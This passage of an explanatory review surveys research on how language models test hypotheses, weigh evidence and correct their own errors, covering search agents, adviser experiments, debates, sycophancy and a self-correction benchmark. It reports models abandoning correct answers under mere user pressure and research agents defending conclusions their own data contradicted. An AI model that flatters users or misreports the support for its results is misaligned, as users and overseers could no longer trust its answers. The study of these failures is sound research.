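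### Games in which fitting tests can't help

Klayman and Ha's objection applies to these games too. Several of the rules Jhaveri and colleagues used are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and if a guess is too broad, a test that fits the guess can expose the error. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their rules are generally broad, but they didn't track whether each guess was too broad or too narrow.

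Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticise the earlier study for this in *FALSIFYBENCH*, and use games in which the first guess is usually too narrow. The model sees three things, such as two mammals and a bird, and has to find the category the experimenters have in mind, which might be "animal". A model that first guesses "vertebrate" and keeps naming vertebrates will always get a "yes". It can only discover that the category is wider by naming something outside its guess, such as an insect. The model has up to 20 moves and chooses when to submit an answer.

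Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 75%, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current hypothesis. Its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests was about 2.7, roughly four times Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the number puzzle. Among models without reasoning training, 66% to 82% of tests fitted the hypothesis, and the best of these models solved 41% of games. A preference for fitting tests is therefore common but far from universal. The small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano solved only 12% of games, fewer than any model without reasoning training.

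Models that used a larger share of fitting tests tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared individual games, using a regression that allowed for differences between models, and estimated that a ten-point rise in the share of fitting tests cuts the odds of solving the game by about a third. This is stronger evidence than the number puzzle provides, because the researchers knew in advance which kind of test would usually be informative. But they didn't control which tests the models chose, so a third factor could explain part of the link. For example, a model that readily thinks of "animal" as well as "vertebrate" is more likely both to test an insect and to find the answer.

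The model that played each game also gave the feedback, in a separate conversation. A human checked samples and found that most models' feedback was right 85% to 95% of the time. Errors in the feedback had no clear effect on success once the regression controlled for the choice of tests.

A model also has to decide when it has enough evidence. Hugging Face tested this with Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule by seeing which cards it accepts. After each card, the model stated a tentative rule and its confidence in it, and it lost points if it officially submitted a wrong rule. When models stated 80% confidence, the rule was often right closer to 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was well calibrated but waited 4.6 turns on average before submitting a rule it already had right. The benchmark doesn't record whether each card fitted the model's current hypothesis, so it can't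 show whether models were overconfident because they mostly played cards they expected to fit.

### Searching when the user suggests an answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied models that answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. They wrote fictional collections so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time support the correct author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later records wrongly name Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are irrelevant.

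The model had eight actions per question, each of which was either a keyword search or opening a document. A search returned up to three titles with short snippets. The researchers compared four versions of each question:

- The user asked only the question.
- The user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the model to check.
- The user said the same about the correct author.
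- The user asked the model to state its own initial hypothesis before searching.

A wrong suggestion can lead to a wrong answer at three stages. The model may not find any document supporting the correct answer, may see one in its search results but not open it, or may open it and still give the wrong answer. The table shows how each figure changed, in percentage points, when the user suggested the wrong name. The last column shows how often the model gave that name even after opening counter-evidence, meaning a document that supports the correct author.

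| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence found | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong name given after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 0% |
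| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models, from OpenAI, failed mainly at the first stage, finding counter-evidence. Sol's searches brought up counter-evidence in 75.5% of cases when the user suggested no answer, but in only 34.5% when the user suggested the wrong one. When the user suggested the wrong answer, Sol opened counter-evidence 66 times and never gave the wrong name afterwards. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, found and opened counter-evidence about as often with a wrong suggestion as without one, and their accuracy didn't fall. Qwen3-Next often left the right document unopened in its search results. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 still opened counter-evidence in most cases. Their errors came mainly after they had opened it, although they then gave the user's wrong name less than half the time.

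The models' search queries help explain the difference. After the wrong suggestion, the share of queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol, but only from 16% to 29% for Opus 5 and from 10% to 14% for Sonnet 5. The search tool ranked documents by matching words, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" mostly returned documents about Maren Corvane. Xiao and Yu point out that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from simple repetition of the user's words. Searching for the suggested name is also an obvious and reasonable way to check it, though it can miss the error, as testing a fitting triple can in Wason's puzzle.

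The hypothesis in this experiment came from the user, not the model, so the experiment can't rule out that the models relied on the user's knowledge or tended to agree with the user. When the user suggested the correct name, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna, so correct suggestions also helped the models that wrong ones misled.

The condition closest to self-critique, in which the model stated its own hypothesis, had much smaller effects. Compared with the plain question, accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only statistically reliable change was GLM-5's gain of 9.5 points. This is some evidence against the idea that any stated hypothesis will bias a model's search. But the people and events were fictional, so a model asked for a hypothesis before searching had nothing to base one on. A model that has worked out an answer and written several paragraphs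 in its favour might search differently.

Xiao and Yu also tried two extra instructions alongside the wrong suggestion. The first told the model to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. It raised Sol's accuracy by 40.0 points, almost all it had lost, and Luna's by 30.0. Both models also opened counter-evidence more often. The second told the model to read at least one source for each candidate it had seen, and helped about half as much. A model can follow the second instruction without searching further, so it is unlikely to help much when the correct candidate has never appeared in the results.

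For other models, changes in accuracy did not track changes in how often they opened counter-evidence. The instruction to search for contrary evidence raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points, although the model opened such evidence only 1.5 points more often. It had already been opening the right documents, so the instruction probably changed what it did with them. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, but the results suggest that neither the number of opened documents nor an I:C ratio should be used as a stand-in for accuracy.

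In another experiment, Xiao and Yu filled a model's history with either ten search steps along a dead end or ten irrelevant steps of the same form and length, then let the model continue. Qwen3-Next later reached the productive documents in 87% of cases after the irrelevant steps, but in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models showed smaller reductions, of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none. In a separate comparison, they described the same dead-end work as either the model's own or a previous assistant's. They found no reliable difference for any model, which suggests that the content of the earlier search mattered more than who was said to have done it.

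### Do critiques contain more supporting points?

The most direct test would be to count the points a model makes for and against its own answer when critiquing it. No published study seems to do this. The nearest evidence comes from research agents, which are models that plan and run investigations over many steps.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying chemicals and working out hidden circuits. For a sample of runs, Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and linked related steps. On 25 runs that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

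In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent collected a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 71%, it never updated its beliefs, and in 26%, it revised a belief because of a refutation. Ignored results were less common in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%) than in routine procedures (82%).

The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and the agent had no reason to revise it. It therefore doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Ríos-García and colleagues also didn't report whether agents ignored contradicting results more often than supporting ones, which a test of confirmation bias would need. Their figures show that the agents used evidence carelessly in general, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

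The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol makes an agent record its confidence in each hypothesis before and after testing. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that the agent classed every hypothesis that started above 0.7 as supported, and that none of them ended below 0.5. This could reflect stubbornness or good initial judgement, and telling which would require knowing which hypotheses were true.

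*Position* (2026) describes agents looking for a way to distinguish particles by the times at which signals reach a detector. Four of 15 defended a measurement with physical explanations that their own data contradicted. In one run, the agent tested and rejected a false claim about electrons that the researchers had planted in its instructions. It then chose a measurement itself and supported it with three statements that its own tables contradicted. This resembles the selective scrutiny that Trouche and colleagues found in people, although a single run can't establish a pattern.

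Even an accurate count of supporting and contradicting points could miss a model's failure to answer the right objection, because the count would credit the model with raising it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tested a hypothesis on artificial data and declared it refuted because no method had exceeded 85% accuracy. In its discussion, the agent asked whether its data might be harder than real data and called this plausible. It then dismissed the objection with three arguments that didn't address the difficulty of the data, although an earlier, easier version of its own data had produced 100% accuracy.

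## How a model weighs evidence for and against an answer it has given

Opening the right document helps only if the model then gives its contents the right weight. To measure this, researchers need to know how much the evidence should have changed the model's confidence, but ordinary documents and critiques don't include a figure for this. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) therefore used advice from a source whose accuracy they stated in the prompt.

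### An answer, then an adviser

The researchers' main questions asked for a city's latitude and gave two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. After the model answered, they told it in a second message that another language model had been asked the same question, and how often that other model was right. They had invented this adviser, so they could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100% and make it agree with the model's first answer, disagree, or give no answer. The model then gave its final answer.

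They also hid the model's first answer from it in half of the trials by replacing the answer with "xx". Nobody can run this test on people, because they remember what they have just said. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of "a" and "b" at the point where it was about to name its choice, rather than by asking it how sure it was. They rescaled these probabilities using 40,000 other questions, so that a confidence of 75% would mean being right about 75% of the time. They then tracked confidence in the option the model had chosen first, even when it later switched.

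Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible, a difference called the choice-supportive bias. These averages cover all three kinds of advice, but most of the difference comes from trials in which the adviser disagreed. In those trials, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

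When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed roughly 12% of hidden ones on average. The hidden answers changed by chance, because the model picks its words partly at random and couldn't see what it had picked before. A small part of the bias is therefore just greater consistency when the answer is visible. The effect on confidence is harder to justify. With no advice and a hidden answer, final confidence was almost exactly right. With the answer visible, it was 0.21 too high on average, although the model had no new information about the city.

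### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should have after hearing the advice. Let $p$ be its confidence in its first answer and $q$ the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the new confidence should be

$$p_{\text{oppose}} = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

and if the adviser agrees, it should be

$$p_{\text{support}} = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser is right 70% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.225/0.400, or about 0.56. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 0.525/0.600, or 0.875. The fall (0.19) is larger than the rise (0.125) even though the advice is equally reliable in both cases, so comparing the raw changes would suggest a bias where there is none. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this by dividing each actual change by the change expected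 under Bayes' rule. When the first answer was hidden, confidence changed on average by 2.58 times the expected amount after opposing advice and 1.10 times after supporting advice.

Applied to the example, these averages give a confidence of about 0.27 after disagreement and 0.89 after agreement. The second figure is close to ideal. The first is what Bayes' rule would give if the adviser were right 89% of the time instead of 70%, and it would make the model switch when it should keep its answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, because the real ratios vary with the starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

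The switching data support the same conclusion, though. A model that followed Bayes' rule would switch only when the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 0.96. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, which is chance on a two-option question, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 0.77.

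When the model could see its first answer, it still overweighted opposing advice, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. In the same example, doubling the fall lowers confidence to 0.375, and adding back the boost of 0.21 raises it to about 0.59, close to the ideal 0.56, because the two errors partly cancel. Across all trials with opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and only 0.09 too high with it visible. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so individual judgements could still be much too high or too low.

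The first two columns of the next table show how often each model switched answers after opposing advice. The last two show how far its confidence moved when its first answer was hidden, where 1 is the ideal.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
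| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | no data | no data |

GPT-4o and o1-preview answered harder questions, with answer options that were closer together, and o1-preview answered only 150 per condition. OpenAI doesn't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate o1-preview's confidence. When the adviser was silent, GPT-4o changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time. When the adviser disagreed, it changed a visible answer almost as often as a hidden one. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, didn't follow the advice at all, so its results couldn't be analysed further.

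All of these are older models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested newer ones on scientific hypotheses and found that they differed about threefold in how far 16 pieces of evidence moved them towards the truth. The evidence multiplied the odds on the true outcome by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without thinking mode and by only 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, which moved least. Moving little isn't necessarily a fault, since a model's starting belief may already be well informed. The hypotheses also weren't the models' own earlier answers, so the result provides little evidence about choice-supportive bias.

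### Copying, authorship and a ceiling

A model could stick to its visible answer by copying it without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. In some trials, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, which rules out blind copying. However, a model might rely more on the visible answer when the question is hard, as the latitude questions were.

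Another test used 400 invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't need to recall them. The bias was about as large as before: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. The model therefore doesn't favor a visible answer merely because the answer is written down and the facts are not.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if it is its own. But the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to trust its answer less, so the test changed more than the answer's attribution. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also finds that models may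 favour the options they first chose, based on experiments with 19 models and tasks adapted from research on people. Self-attribution bias, in which models give their own work higher marks, is a separate question.

Kumaran and colleagues found no confirmation bias under these conditions, since the models gave too much weight to opposing advice and roughly the right weight to supporting advice. However, they could show the result for supporting advice only when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed, confidence was mostly above 0.9 already and had little room to rise. Self-critique normally takes place with the answer visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model reviewing its own answer overweights support for it.

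Models may overreact to bad news whether or not it contradicts anything they have said. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found something like this in estimates of whether a patient would need ventilation. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates 19.7 percentage points further than matched evidence of improvement. Such an overreaction can't explain Gemma's behaviour in the latitude results, because latitudes have no good or bad direction, but in a less neutral task it could easily be mistaken for a response to criticism.

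The order of evidence matters too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models come fairly close to Bayesian updating by default when judging whether to convict. But the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. A critique that ends with a minor objection might therefore have more influence than its content justifies.

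### When opposition makes a model more confident

In debates, models' confidence rose instead. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each of its speeches. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3% at the end. Since only one side can win, the average over both sides should be 50% however good the arguments are. In 61.7% of debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

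Confidence in winning also rose when a model debated a copy of itself, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told both copies that they had a 50% chance of winning, their confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. This rules out the explanation that each model thought its opponent was weaker.

These debates differ from the latitude test in several ways that could matter. The researchers assigned the sides, so a model could report high confidence in winning while thinking its side was wrong. The opponent had an interest in disagreeing, whereas the adviser in the latitude test came with a stated accuracy. The models also spent three rounds writing arguments for their own side. This last difference is the most relevant to self-critique, because a model that defends its answer at length fills the conversation with supporting text. Prasad and Nguyen didn't test whether this caused the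 rise in confidence. To test it, they would need to compare these models with models that read the same opposing arguments but wrote none of their own.

### Correct feedback that doesn't produce a correct answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models much better criticism than they would normally get. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the error, using the answer key and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all. This is a form of oracle feedback, and because only wrong answers received it, the experiment couldn't measure a harm rate.

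Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below that level on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong. Depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking, 63% to 100% of these failures came after clear and accurate feedback that Claude failed to use. Two people checked samples of the labels and agreed with 96% of them. The 100% figures include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so they are based on only a few cases.

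Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but the label covers any failure to turn good feedback into a right answer. In one task, models had to multiply ordinary five-digit numbers as if they were in base 16, and none got above 20%. A model that can't do this arithmetic will fail even if it accepts that its last answer was wrong. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that models resist feedback. Models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told these were wrong, although trying each of the others would eventually have produced the right answer. Generating 25 new answers and discarding those already tried helped, but not enough to reach the target.

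High confidence doesn't seem to be why models stay stuck on some questions after feedback. On five-digit multiplication, two Llama models' confidence in their first attempt had no clear relation to their accuracy after feedback. How well known the people and things in a question were didn't matter either, and neither did the number of steps a problem took. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

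This can be reconciled with the latitude results. On a two-option question, an adviser who disagrees has already named the alternative, and the model only has to accept it. In *Feedback Friction*, the model has to work out the right answer, so it may lose all confidence in its old answer without finding a better one. The detail in the feedback also made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only "The answer is wrong!"

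### Facts the model remembers

An older experiment, often cited as evidence of confirmation bias in language models, found that models nearly always accepted passages contradicting their remembered answers when those were the only passages they saw. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had models answer factual questions from memory and write a short passage supporting each answer. ChatGPT then wrote an equally fluent passage for a different answer. When shown two passages contradicting their memory and none supporting it, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%, counting only cases where they chose one of the two answers.

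Given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 chose the remembered answer 65.4% of the time. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, it still chose that answer 50.3% of the time. ChatGPT showed no such preference, choosing the remembered answer only 43.0% of the time with one passage on each side. Other models' choices depended heavily on the order of the passages. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first, but 82.8% when it came second.

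GPT-4's preference for its remembered answers may also have been reasonable. If two equally reliable passages contradict each other, Bayes' rule leaves the model's prior unchanged. GPT-4's remembered answers were right about half the time, while most of the alternatives were wrong because the researchers had made them by swapping in another name of the same kind. The remembered answer was therefore more likely to be right. Ignoring two independent passages against one would be harder to defend, but the contradicting passages weren't independent evidence, because ChatGPT had been instructed to write them.

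The coherence of the counter-evidence also mattered. Earlier researchers had made counter-evidence by replacing a name in a true passage, which can produce a text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues found that models mostly kept their answers from memory when given such passages. Rejecting evidence that contradicts itself is good judgement, so a high rate of unchanged answers is evidence of bias only if the counter-evidence was credible.

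### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Two studies from 2026 separate good reasons for changing an answer from bad ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. They measured how often a model gives up a right answer when a user merely disagrees, and how often it corrects a wrong one when it gets useful information. In the pressure condition, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the evidence condition, the model got a reference note, presented either with no stated author or as something the user believed.

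These are the averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a note | Corrected by the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure than to correct a wrong one when given a note. Qwen3-8B resisted pressure much better and used the notes only slightly less. All four models corrected fewer answers when the note came from the user, which is surprising because they readily defer to the user's unsupported opinion. It may be easier for a model to follow a stated opinion than to extract an answer from a passage.

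Some of the corrections may overstate how well models use evidence. In one example, a model asked who composed Violin Concerto No. 1 answers Tchaikovsky, then switches to Max Bruch after reading a note about Bruch's concerto. Several composers wrote a first violin concerto, so the note also clarified which one the question meant. Ma and colleagues didn't report how often a false note, worded just as confidently, would have changed a right answer.

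Training a model to resist pressure could make it worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking task, such training cut the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B lost under pressure by 32.9 points, but also cut the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after a note by 53.7 points. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since on questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training cut the losses by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components were involved in both behaviours, which may be why changing one so often changes the other.

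A more precise test is to withdraw evidence that the model has already used. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten models three candidates and told them to choose the one with priority, or the one with the highest score if none had priority. In one case, A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B had priority. The models chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score, but in other cases the right choice changed.

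All ten models got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% when the answer should change and 46.7% when it should stay the same. A model could get the higher score without weighing evidence, by dropping any answer that had lost its original support, and the lower score suggests that models often did this. The same pattern appeared in two sets of logic problems, but in a task about tracking events over time the models did slightly better when the answer should stay the same (64.5% against 56.4%).

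A short chain of thought raised accuracy on the unchanged candidates from 46.7% to 74.5% and barely affected the others. Instructions helped much less. Park and colleagues prompted five of the models to verify their previous answer, which is close to an ordinary request for self-critique. Accuracy over the four tasks rose by an average of 0.8 points when the answer should stay the same and fell by 1.7 points when it should change. Asking the models to review the remaining evidence worked a little better, raising accuracy by 3.2 and 1.9 points respectively.

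### From outside advice to the model's own criticism

Outside advice is a reasonable stand-in for self-critique once an objection is in the conversation and the model has to decide how to respond. The latitude and retraction experiments suggest that many models overreact to objections and give up answers that the evidence still supports, as GPT-3.5 did with the yogurt problem. Stubbornness is therefore a poor general explanation for failures of self-correction, although models do tend to hold to an answer more when they can see it.

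The comparison is weaker on how much an objection should count, because Kumaran and colleagues stated the adviser's accuracy, but nobody tells a model how reliable its own critiques are. When a model is usually right, even a fairly good critic's objections can be mostly mistaken. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, then objects to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It objects to nine right answers and six wrong ones, so 60% of the answers it objects to are right.

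A model's agreement with itself should also count for less than an adviser's agreement, because the adviser was supposedly a separate model that might make different mistakes. If a model misremembers a city's latitude when it answers, it is likely to misremember it again when it checks, so the check adds little or nothing to the evidence for the answer. The model would become overconfident if it gave its own agreement the weight that Bayes' rule allows for an independent adviser's.

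In all of these experiments, someone else supplied the objection, the note or the retraction. A model working alone has to produce its own objection first, which ChatGPT rarely did on the maths problems in *Self-Refine*. A model will not correct an error that its critique doesn't mention, however much weight it gives to criticism.

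## Finding the same error in its own words and in the user's

A critic has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. A model can do one of these without the others. In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 repaired the answer but identified a correct sentence as the mistake.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well models detect flaws with how well they describe them. They trained OpenAI models to write answers, judge whether an answer was flawed, and write critiques. They generated pairs of answers and chose the better one either by the model's judgement or by the seriousness of the flaw named in the model's critique, after checking that the critique was valid. For summaries, the judgements picked better answers than the critiques did, so the models could apparently detect flaws that they didn't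 describe. Larger models showed the same gap. For addition problems, the critiques picked better answers.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each. GPT-4 was the most accurate at locating that step, but scored only 52.9%. PaLM 2, the only model reviewing its own work, scored about 25%.

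The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. On puzzles about people swapping objects, it corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers but changed 6.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. When it rewrote a randomly chosen step instead, it corrected 20.4% of its wrong answers, so some of the corrections came from trying again. Tyen and colleagues concluded that locating mistakes was the main obstacle to self-correction.

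Reasoning models have since become much better at locating mistakes. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test and found that OpenAI's o3 located 64% to 92% of them, depending on the puzzle, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. Mistakes in mathematics may be harder to locate. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggle to do so even when they can see a correct solution.

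### One error in two places

A model may miss an error in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To tell these apart, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message. In one version of Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues a turn that already begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. The model ends its turn without comment in the first version and corrects the error in the second.

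The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the letter after A being C.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake that leads to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder maths problems, with mistakes that language models had really made.

Let $P_{\text{own}}$ be the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own turn, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share when it is in the user's. The self-correction blind spot is the proportional loss:

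$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

On GSM8K-SC, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when the error was in its own. Its blind spot was therefore $1 - 0.655/0.974$, or 32.8%. The blind spot averaged 41.4% over the three sets and was largest, at 57.2%, on the trivial questions, where Sonnet 4 clearly had the knowledge it needed.

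The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning training or ran with thinking mode off. The table shows their average accuracy. The last column gives the result when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

| Set of errors | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
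| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off corrected 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large when the absolute loss in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 88.9% on PRM800K-SC, where its accuracy was 18.1% with the error in the user's turn and 2.0% with the error in its own.

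Moving the error between the model's answer and the user's message also changes what the model is likely to do next. A user who writes down a question and a wrong answer seems to want a response, whereas a model that has just stated its answer may be finished. Neither version asks for a review, so a low score may mean that the model never checked the answer, rather than that it checked and approved it. The comparison doesn't measure how models respond when explicitly asked to review their own work.

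### Errors the models made themselves

Most of the errors in the benchmark are off-policy, meaning that they didn't come from the model under test. Tsui also tested three small models with on-policy errors, which each model had made itself and left uncorrected. These errors came from two existing collections of mathematical and factual answers. When a model's own earlier error appeared in a user's message, the model reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

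The same models had done far better on the planted errors. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the GSM8K-SC errors when they were in the user's turn, but only 6.4% of its own mathematical errors from one collection. Some of that difference comes from harder problems in the collection, since leaving out two sets of competition problems raised the 6.4% to 12.5%.

The 64.5% and the 4.3% to 10.8% measure different things. The blind spot is how far a model's correction rate falls, relative to its rate for errors in the user's turn, when the errors are in its own turn. The second range is the share of errors the model had already missed that it corrects after they are moved to the user's turn. Applying the blind-spot formula to these errors would always give 100%, because $P_{\text{own}}$ is zero by definition, even if the model corrected only one in a hundred after the move.

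The planted errors also differ in kind from the model's own. Many are ones the model would never have made, so it usually has the knowledge to correct them. An error of its own may reflect a gap in its knowledge, and the model will probably miss such an error wherever it appears. For these three models, moving missed errors to the user's turn led them to catch roughly one in ten at best.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, because a model could have that knowledge and still miss the error in both places. Some of the corrections could also be lucky second attempts. Tsui acknowledges that the 64.5% comes from planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

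Newer models repeat their own mistakes in longer conversations. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos as new clues arrived. When a clue ruled out a model's previous answer, 14 open models repeated that answer in 29.0% to 65.0% of cases, and four frontier models, including GPT-5.4, did so in 14.7% to 29.4%.

For three of the models tested, removing or hiding their earlier replies worked about as well as having the user tell them which answers were wrong. The earlier replies therefore seem to cause part of the problem. This is only indirect support for a blind spot, because the wrong answers were removed or hidden rather than moved to the user's turn.

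### Few corrections in the training data

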